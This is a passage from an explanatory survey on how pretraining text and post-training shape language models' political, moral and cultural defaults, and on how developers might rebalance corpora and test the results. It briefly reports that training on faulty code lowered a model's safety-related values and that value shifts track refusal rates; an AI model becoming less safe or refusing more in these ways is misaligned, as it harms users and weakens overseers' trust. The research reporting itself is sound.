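Post-training sharpened the moral distinction for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, blurred all five distinctions in Qwen2.5 7B, and left those in Llama 3.1 70B almost unchanged. Pushing the models' internal states along the direction for each distinction while they answered a moral questionnaire moved their answers as expected in 68 of 70 cases. Post-training made the Llama and Mistral models more responsive to these pushes and the Qwen models two to four times less responsive.

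A model that can tell loyalty from care doesn't necessarily prefer either, because it needs the distinction to predict what both conservatives and liberals write. The experiment supports the view that the corpus supplies the moral concepts and post-training adjusts how much they matter, but it doesn't show where a particular verdict comes from.

### How example answers set a stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that models expressed during post-training. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on either WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of generated tasks. During training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

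The choice of training examples made a large difference. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and most of that rise came in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only one point and the supportive share by 15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat teaches neutrality because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and if so, Llama's neutral default came from OpenAI's post-training of GPT-3.5.

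The researchers concluded that ordinary preference training afterwards had little effect on the model's values, because the better and worse answers in a standard dataset mostly take the same stance. This makes the reward gap between stances in the formula close to zero. When they built pairs of answers that did differ in stance, preference training changed the model's values. But the effect of ordinary preference training was not always small. Depending on the method, it raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by between 1 and 27 percentage points.

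Some defaults that appear in post-training depend heavily on the wording of the question. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) sent OLMo 3 7B a set of 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as naming a random popular butterfly. When the model kept giving one answer, they checked whether it made the same choice in everyday situations, such as decorating a birthday invitation. Answers that carried over to these situations rose only from 9.8% of requests in the base model to 12.6% after all post-training, while answers that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

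A researcher who compares a base model with its assistant using a single wording may therefore credit post-training with many new defaults that hold only for that wording. But some lasting choices did differ from the base model's, since even among the choices that were most stable after training on example answers, only 62.3% matched the base model's favourite. Preferences about butterflies have no moral stakes, so these percentages may not apply to values.

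How much prejudice a model shows also depends on how researchers test for it. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites evidence that models show little racial prejudice when a prompt names a person's race, but a good deal when the prompt signals race through African American English, particularly after training on human feedback. Post-training may teach a model what to say about a sensitive subject without removing the associations it learned from its pretraining text.

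### Trying to predict the change

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study posted on an online forum, tried to understand how post-training data changes a model's values well enough to predict the changes before training. It first ranked 265 values in OLMo 3 7B at each training stage, using 43,960 requests that each set two values against each other. The rankings changed most during training on instruction examples and preference pairs, and little in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. Values related to safety rose during training on the instruction examples and fell again during training on the preference pairs.

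To predict which values would rise, the authors then compared the model's internal representation of a dataset with its representation of each value. The predictions were generally better than chance, but they call the results "somewhat inconclusive". One reason is that many of the values move together with the model's general willingness to refuse requests, so a method that detects only a change in refusals can appear to predict dozens of values. They wrote a second test that avoids refusals, but the values still tended to move together.

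An auditor of post-training data needs to know what the model already does as well as what the examples contain. Training on a dataset meant to teach harmlessness made OLMo less safe. The dataset's preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones but less safe than what OLMo would have written by itself. Training on another dataset, which contained only faulty computer code, lowered some safety-related values. Comparing the meaning of the text did not predict this drop, but using the model's internal states predicted it moderately well.

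### Losing the other side

Dierking and colleagues tested what happens when all the training pushes a model in the same direction. They used questions on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of each dimension. They left questions about work and family out of the training to see whether the effect would spread to new topics.

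When trained on example answers, the models chose the side those answers favored on nearly all the test questions within a small part of the first pass through the data. This happened whichever side the training favored, even if the base model had leaned the other way, so these defaults came from post-training. The effect also carried over to the topics of work and family.

Steerability lasted longer but eventually declined too. A model trained to be individualist could at first still answer as a collectivist when told to, but after more training it chose the individualist answer whatever the instruction. Preference training and reward training had the same effect, and a larger β made it worse. The decline came later in free writing, and some models could still argue for a position they no longer selected from a list.

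The researchers then tested whether the models were refusing to give the other side's answer or could no longer identify it. They showed a model both answers and asked which one matched a described outlook. This ability declined at nearly the same rate as steerability, and outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures. After a little training on this recognition task alone, Llama 3.1 went from near zero to over 90% on both recognition and steerability, while its default mostly stayed the same.

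Such a quick recovery suggests that the model had not lost its knowledge of the other outlook. But some of the gain may come from practice with similar wording, because the recognition questions closely resemble the steering instructions. Commercial post-training also combines many aims and rarely pushes a single cultural value so hard, so the experiment shows a risk but doesn't measure how far any real chatbot has shifted. It does make the earlier example about Sunday trading, where naming a country brought back the minority's answer, less reassuring, because one-sided post-training can stop that from working.

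Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to protect the mix. The developer sets a target share for each viewpoint, and training penalises departures from it. In the ideal solution, a viewpoint's share is proportional to

(share under reward training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly). In the first example, reward training had raised a 60% answer to 91.7%. With the original 60 to 40 split as the target and α at 0.5, it would settle at 80.3%. A preliminary test on a Llama 3 model moved the mix of viewpoints on one dimension closer to its target while rewards pushed another dimension to one side. Someone still has to choose the target, and the makeup of the corpus has no special claim to be the right one.

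### Which stage explains which default

The corpus best explains a model's background assumptions. People who compare two answers about tax or holidays probably seldom choose one for its spelling or because it assumes American law, so these features have little effect on the reward and the proportions from pretraining survive. Nayeem and Rafiei's results fit this, since their base models already favoured American forms before post-training strengthened that preference.

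Broad political and moral leanings seem to depend on both pretraining and post-training. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, and its post-training data leans further left than its pretraining corpus. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* reports that base models are often fairly neutral politically and that instruction-trained ones lean further left. The most likely explanation is that the corpus creates a weak lean that post-training strengthens, but a determined developer can reverse it. Pretraining text can also have a lasting effect. In the alignment experiment by Tice and colleagues, about two thirds of the difference between models pretrained on two different corpora survived post-training.

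Post-training better explains whether a model takes a side, stays neutral or refuses, and why models differ between companies whose corpora overlap. It probably also explains Qwen's preference for China. It probably does not explain the gap that Waight and colleagues found between a model's Chinese and English answers, because similar gaps varied with press freedom in other countries. A developer who changes only the pretraining corpus should therefore expect the clearest results on assumptions that the post-training data does not address.

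## Rebalancing a corpus

Because many background assumptions survive post-training, a developer who wants to change them may have to change the pretraining text. The developer can remove or repeat existing documents, add others, or generate new ones. Each method requires the developer to choose a target, because an audit can measure the current ratio, such as Dolma3's 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, but can't determine what the ratio should be.

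### Choosing a target

The simplest target for political text is equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents. This treats the two main sides of American politics alike, which should reassure users on both sides. But "left" and "right" mean Democratic and Republican in these counts, so the target is a poor fit for most other countries.

Equal totals also don't produce balance on individual issues. RefinedWeb has about 2.27 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, so a developer could equalize the totals by showing the model each right-leaning document 2.27 times. If only right-leaning documents take the right-wing side of an issue, the text on free-market policy would still lean left, with 901 documents in favour and 1,153 against. But on migration, a nearly even split of 234 documents for restrictions and 280 against would become 531 for and 280 against.

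Ceron and colleagues object on principle to giving every opinion an equal chance, because doing so could spread views that violate constitutions or human rights, such as defences of Nazism. This is a strong argument against balancing all opinions, but a weaker one against balancing two mainstream parties.

A developer could match each language's share of the text to its share of the world's speakers, or each country's share to its share of the world's population. This target is independent of what is on the web and gives every person the same weight, but it is hard to reach. For example, Arabic's share of Common Crawl's pages would have to grow almost sixfold to match its share of the world's speakers.

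Population shares also don't determine whose writing represents a country. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore across ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups. Their estimates of a community's values shifted when they used another culture as a stand-in or included only some subgroups. A corpus could therefore contain India's share of the world's text and still misrepresent Indians if most of the Indian text came from English-speaking professionals in large cities.

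Another option is to put accuracy before balance. Equal numbers of documents affirming and denying that human activity warms the climate would teach the model to doubt a true claim. But accuracy can't settle whether a carbon tax is fair, and many documents mix a factual claim with a policy demand. Someone also has to judge what is accurate, and a classifier trained to do this may be biased itself.

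Ceron and colleagues prefer to document the corpus fully rather than set a target, so that people can trace a model's behaviour to its training text. Documentation is useful whatever else a developer does, and it doesn't require anyone to decide on the right mix of opinions. But it doesn't change the model's defaults, and few chatbot users will have read it.

Different kinds of text need different targets. On factual questions, accuracy should come first. For small languages, a minimum amount of text is a more realistic target than a share proportional to their number of speakers. For contested policies, a target for each issue makes more sense than a single overall balance between left and right. The developer should publish the targets it chooses.

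### Removing text

Removal is the cheapest method, since it needs no new text. To equalise Dolma3, where 3.84% of documents lean left and 2.17% lean right, a developer would remove

1 − 2.17 / 3.84 = 0.43

or 43% of the left-leaning documents. That is only 1.67% of the whole corpus, or one document in 60.

The same method would discard too much text if it were used to balance languages. If three languages make up 90%, 9% and 1% of a corpus, cutting the larger two to the size of the smallest removes 97% of the text.

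Removing even a few documents can harm the model if they differ from the rest in more than their politics. Removing left-leaning documents at random would also remove some well-edited reporting, and facts about subjects those documents cover more often, such as renewable energy. A developer can limit this by removing documents proportionally within each topic and type of source. Signs of failure include lower accuracy on those subjects and a reduced ability to present the left-wing case on request.

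### How labelling errors change the answer

The 43% figure was calculated as if the language models had labelled every document correctly. When Ceron and colleagues tested their combined classifier on news articles, it correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On a smaller set of documents sampled from Dolma, it identified 81% and 89%. It can also mislabel neutral documents as left- or right-leaning. The table shows how each kind of error would change the calculation.

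| Assumption about the labels | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Left-leaning documents to remove |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.77 | 43% |
| Misses documents as often as in the Dolma sample | 1.94 | 49% |
| Misses documents as often as in the news test | 2.25 | 56% |
| Wrongly labels 1% of neutral documents left | 1.34 | 25% |
| Wrongly labels 1% of neutral documents right | 3.12 | 68% |

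A developer can remove only the documents that the classifier finds. At the news test's rates, the true share of left-leaning documents in the corpus would be 6.51%, and that of right-leaning ones 2.89%. To equalise them, the developer would have to remove left-leaning documents amounting to 3.62% of the corpus, which is about 94% of the 3.84% that the classifier labelled left-leaning. The classifier would have missed most of the left-leaning text that remained, perhaps because its lean is subtler.

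False labels on neutral documents are the harder problem, because their number depends on how much neutral text there is. The researchers cut the 2,659 neutral articles in their news collection to 1,148 to match the number of left-leaning ones, which made the test set 39% neutral. The classifier labelled about 14% of the neutral articles, or roughly 160, as left-leaning or right-leaning, compared with about 1,150 left-leaning and right-leaning articles that it labelled correctly. False labels on neutral articles were therefore a fairly minor problem in this test.

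In Dolma3, which is about 94% neutral, the same rate would produce more false labels than the classifier assigned in total. The true rate must be much lower, but the balanced test can't show how much lower.

To find out, a developer needs people to read a random sample from the corpus itself, including documents that the classifier labeled neutral. The sample has to be large, because if the classifier misses left-leaning documents as often as it did in the news test, only about 28 of every 1,000 documents labeled neutral would lean left.

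Counting documents by publisher avoids labelling each article but gives yet another answer. Ceron and colleagues matched labelled documents to large American news outlets. Documents from left-leaning outlets made up 1.09% of Dolma3 and those from right-leaning outlets 0.20%. Equalising the two shares would require removing 82% of the documents from left-leaning outlets. It would also leave most political text untouched, because these outlets supply only about a fifth of the documents labelled left or right.

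### Repeating text

A developer can also balance left- and right-leaning documents in Dolma3 without removing any, by giving the right-leaning ones a weight of 1.77. The model would then train on every right-leaning document once and on 77% of them a second time.

Developers have long used repetition to give small languages more weight. The usual rule makes each language's new share proportional to its original share raised to a power:

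new share of language i = pᵢ^α / Σ pⱼ^α

Here pᵢ is the language's original share, and the sum runs over all languages. An α of 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and an α of 0 makes them equal. Some papers give the "temperature" τ = 1/α instead.

Raising shares of 90%, 9% and 1% to the power α = 0.3 gives 0.969, 0.486 and 0.251, which add up to 1.706. Dividing each by the sum gives new shares of 56.8%, 28.5% and 14.7%. The table compares these with the results of other settings. The last column assumes that the model trains on as many tokens as the corpus contains.

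| Rule | Largest language (%) | Middle language (%) | Smallest language (%) | Passes through the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| α = 0.7 | 80.5 | 16.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| α = 0.3 | 56.8 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| α = 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Equal shares, but at most 4 passes | 60 | 36 | 4 | 4 |

The last row follows a method called UniMax, which *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes. UniMax limits the number of passes over each language's text, gives the small languages as much training as that limit allows, and divides the rest evenly among the other languages.

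Giving small languages more weight in a corpus leaves less for large ones. When Gamayun's developers did this by lowering α from 0.7 to 0.3, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell by 9% for a low-resource language and rose by 13% for a high-resource one.

Rebalancing can have side effects on languages whose own text hasn't changed. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. English always made up 40% of the tokens, and they divided the rest among 25 to 400 languages, using either natural shares or shares adjusted with an α of about 0.3. With 400 languages, the model trained on natural shares averaged 49.6% on English tests, compared with 42.1% for the one trained on adjusted shares.

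The researchers think that English benefits from text in related languages such as German and French, which the adjusted shares reduce. This can't be the whole explanation, because with 25 languages the gap in test scores was almost as large, at 6.9 points, even though the two models predicted English text about equally well.

The amount of text in a language may matter more than its share. In another experiment, with 30 languages, Foroutan and colleagues kept 90 billion tokens of non-English text and added English on top. The models' predictions in the other languages barely got worse, even when English made up 60% of the total. When the researchers instead fixed the total, so that English displaced other text, those predictions got worse once English passed about 40%. These results suggest that adding text in small languages is better than cutting English, but the researchers measured language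 skill, not values.

### How often repetition helps

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text with fresh text. They trained models on the same text for between one and 16 passes, and worked out how much new text would have produced the same improvement. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. With more passes the average value of the repeats fell, and it reached half that of fresh text after

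R ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D is the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. This comes to about four or five passes for a model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. An influential 2023 study had found that up to four passes were nearly as good as fresh data.

On these figures, giving right-leaning documents a weight of 1.77 does almost no harm. Even the weight of 2.25 implied by the news test means fewer than three passes over those documents. But when a language's text is repeated almost 15 times, it is well past the point where repeats are half as useful as new text.

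Small languages are also the least suited to repetition. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) trained models for up to 100 passes on sets of 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens, and found that models kept improving for more passes on the larger sets. The best number of passes also depends on the size of the model. With the same billion tokens, Chai and Xiong's 127-million-parameter model did best after about 15 passes, and their 2-billion-parameter model after about four.

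Repeating text too many times can worsen a model's performance as well as waste computation. Earlier formulas assumed that each pass was worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction were 0.8, endless repetition would be worth five times the original text, and performance would level off there. But *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that performance got worse when a target domain was repeated too often. A warning sign is that the model keeps improving on text it has already seen while its predictions on new text in the same language get worse.

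Rebalancing usually repeats only part of a corpus, which harms prediction less than repeating all of it. Chai and Xiong drew half of a model's training tokens from a set that appeared eight times in training. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, this raised the prediction penalty by 0.022 bits per byte of text, while using a set that appeared twice raised it by at most 0.004 in any model. Spacing mattered more, since training on the same batch several times in a row raised the penalty by up to 0.46. Repeats should therefore be far apart and spread over many documents.

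The researchers used small models in these experiments and measured only how well the models predict text. Repeating a document gives its view more weight but adds no new author or argument. If half of a language's 500 sites are religious, repeating every site ten times doesn't change how religious its speakers appear.

### Adding text from new sources

New text avoids that problem if it comes from different people. FineWeb2 is the most obvious source for small languages. Penedo and colleagues adapted its filters to each language instead of using English rules for all of them. One filter discards documents when the language detector's confidence falls below a cut-off. A single strict cut-off would have discarded much usable Swahili. Arabic and Russian models did best with a cut-off above 0.8, while Swahili models did best at around 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the documents.

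The researchers tested each step by training separate models in nine languages, and their text produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora. They measured the models' reading comprehension, general knowledge and reasoning, but not their values. They also offer a way to repeat documents according to their quality and how many copies the crawl contained. This changes which publishers have the most weight, so any audit of the corpus should come afterward.

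*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes about 2 trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text that ordinary web crawls mostly miss. The collections cover government documents, cultural heritage, science, the web, computer code and structured data. Nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens each, and none of the text is machine-translated. When the researchers checked FineWeb's 1,000 largest sites, they found less than 2% of the pages in their own corpus.

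Text that differs from the web can still be strongly skewed. Much of the cultural collection dates from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, because copyright on newer books has not expired. The corpus's developers took heritage material only from institutions in the United States and the European Union, and the legal and administrative documents also come mostly from there. Adding the whole corpus to reduce American influence might therefore strengthen nineteenth-century European attitudes, including those on race and marriage that models trained on old text reproduce. The cultural collection records when each document was written, so a developer can select by date.

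Adding new text costs more than repeating existing text, because someone has to find the new text, clean it and settle the rights. A developer should suspect that the effort has failed if the number of documents from a place rises much faster than the number of independent websites, or if most of the new pages are translations.

Labelling text by origin might reduce the need for new text. *MAPLE* (2026) trained models with information about where each document came from. These models predicted text from each continent better and needed fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy. The study concludes that one global model can keep several regional patterns apart. This would help a user who names a country, but without a label in the prompt, the model could still draw on whichever region has the most text. The study tested text prediction and question answering but did not measure values.

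### Generating text

A language model can write as much text as a developer wants, on any subject and from any viewpoint. The experiment that added documents about well-behaved AI systems showed that such text can strongly affect a model trained on it. The danger is that the text also carries the generating model's own defaults into the corpus.

In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had models act out social situations adapted to different cultures, then used the conversations for further training. The trained models matched World Values Survey answers more closely across several model families. Because the models were already pretrained, the study doesn't show what effect the same conversations would have in a pretraining corpus.

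Generated speakers may be poor substitutes for real ones. Yao and colleagues found that when models imitate members of a culture, their answers vary less than people's do and reflect some subgroups much more than others. Telling a model which culture to imitate brought its answers closer to those of real participants but did not remove the problem. Training on such text might move a model's average answer towards a country's average while erasing the disagreement among that country's people. Before using generated text, developers should compare its spread of opinions with survey results and check whether the same few arguments and characters recur.

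Training on survey answers is not a reliable alternative. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) adapted Llama models to single cultures using World Values Survey data and tested each version on every culture. Each version should have done best on its own culture's questions, but no such pattern appeared. A model that improves on one country's survey after training may therefore have learned something general, such as how to answer surveys, rather than that country's values.

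### National models before and after

Many countries now have models trained for their own languages, and some of these started as global models. Comparing one of these with the global model it started from tests the effect of the added regional text.

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) placed six models built for Indian users and six global ones on the Inglehart-Welzel map of cultural values. With ordinary English prompts, every Indian model was farther from India than the United States was. Sarvam-M came closest of the Indian models, but Mistral 3.1, the global model it was built from, was closer still.

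The researchers then asked 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each one, they subtracted a model's similarity to Americans from its similarity to Indians and divided the result by the distance between the two countries. A score of 1 means fully Indian and −1 fully American. Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, closer to the American end than its starting model. The researchers could not run this test on GPT-4o, and none of the other 11 models leaned significantly towards India. On one question, 53% of Indians surveyed called military rule a somewhat or very good way to govern, but Sarvam-M gave a 98% probability to "very bad".

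That example also shows why matching national opinion may be a poor target. Many developers would not want a model to favour military rule in India, regardless of public opinion there. The more useful finding is that regional training didn't reliably shift the models' views.

Cultural knowledge didn't reliably improve either. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about customs in each country, before and after regional training.

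| Global model → Indian model | Questions about India (%) | Questions about the United States (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

Only Aryabhatta gained on Indian questions, and it lost more on American ones. With just 46 questions about India and 20 about the United States, changes of two or three points mean little. Gajendra's losses are large enough to suggest that regional training can displace knowledge.

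Prompts in Hindi produced significant but small leans towards Indian opinion in two of the Indian models, at 7% and 4% of the possible range. The researchers also asked 115 Indians to write short texts, most of them with AI suggestions. Sarvam-M's suggestions made their writing more Western or more exoticised, much as GPT-4o's did.

Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text rooted in Indian culture, especially in pretraining. This is plausible, but their study can't confirm it, because the models also differ in their later training. The results are evidence that adding local-language text to a finished model is not enough to give it local values. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of including more Indian writing in the corpus from the start.

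The evidence on viewpoint is also indirect. Feng and colleagues moved small models left or right with partisan text, but they added that text at the end of training and did not correct an existing corpus. Ceron and colleagues leave to future work how far changing the text would change a model's stances. A developer who equalised Dolma3 therefore could not predict the result well. Training towards a chosen distribution of views after pretraining might be cheaper.

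### Checking that a change worked

A check of whether rebalancing worked should start with the corpus. A developer who used a classifier to pick documents for removal can't use the same classifier to confirm that the corpus is now balanced, because it would miss the same documents again. People, or at least a different classifier, should label a fresh random sample.

The next step is to train small models from scratch on the old and new mixes, with everything else the same. Training another model on a third mix helps separate the effect of viewpoint from the effect of changing the corpus at all. If the new mix removes 1.67% of the documents because they lean left, the third should remove the same number at random from the same topics and types of source.

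Measuring the effect of rebalancing requires training more than one model on each version of the corpus. Suppose the share of left-leaning answers has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across models trained on identical text. With one model per version, the difference between versions has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points, so a 5-point shift could easily be chance. With four models per version, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 2.1 points, and the same shift would be fairly convincing.

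Every version of the model should get the same questions, prompts and settings. When Nguyen and Ahmad made their instructions either friendlier or more combative, the models on average moved towards self-expression and secular values. A developer who changed the tone between the before and after tests could mistake that movement for an effect of the new training text. One model, Qwen2.5-3B, hardly moved, so a developer can't assume the size of this error from other models.

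Survey questions should be only part of the test. Yao and colleagues found that people's answers to general value questionnaires only weakly predicted what they put first in concrete situations, and that people with different priorities often gave similar answers. Testers should also give the model everyday dilemmas, chosen by people from the culture concerned, and ask it to explain which considerations it put first. Al Ghussin and colleagues found no ready-made test for 21% of the combinations of region and cultural topic they examined.

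A change aimed at one group should help that group most. If adding Nigerian text moves a model's answers equally towards those of Nigerians and Norwegians, the cause is probably something other than Nigerian values. The developer should also repeat the tests of general accuracy, of knowledge about each affected topic and country, and of the model's ability to argue for views it doesn't hold by default. Finally, the developer should put all versions through the same post-training and test them again, because users will never see a difference that post-training removes.
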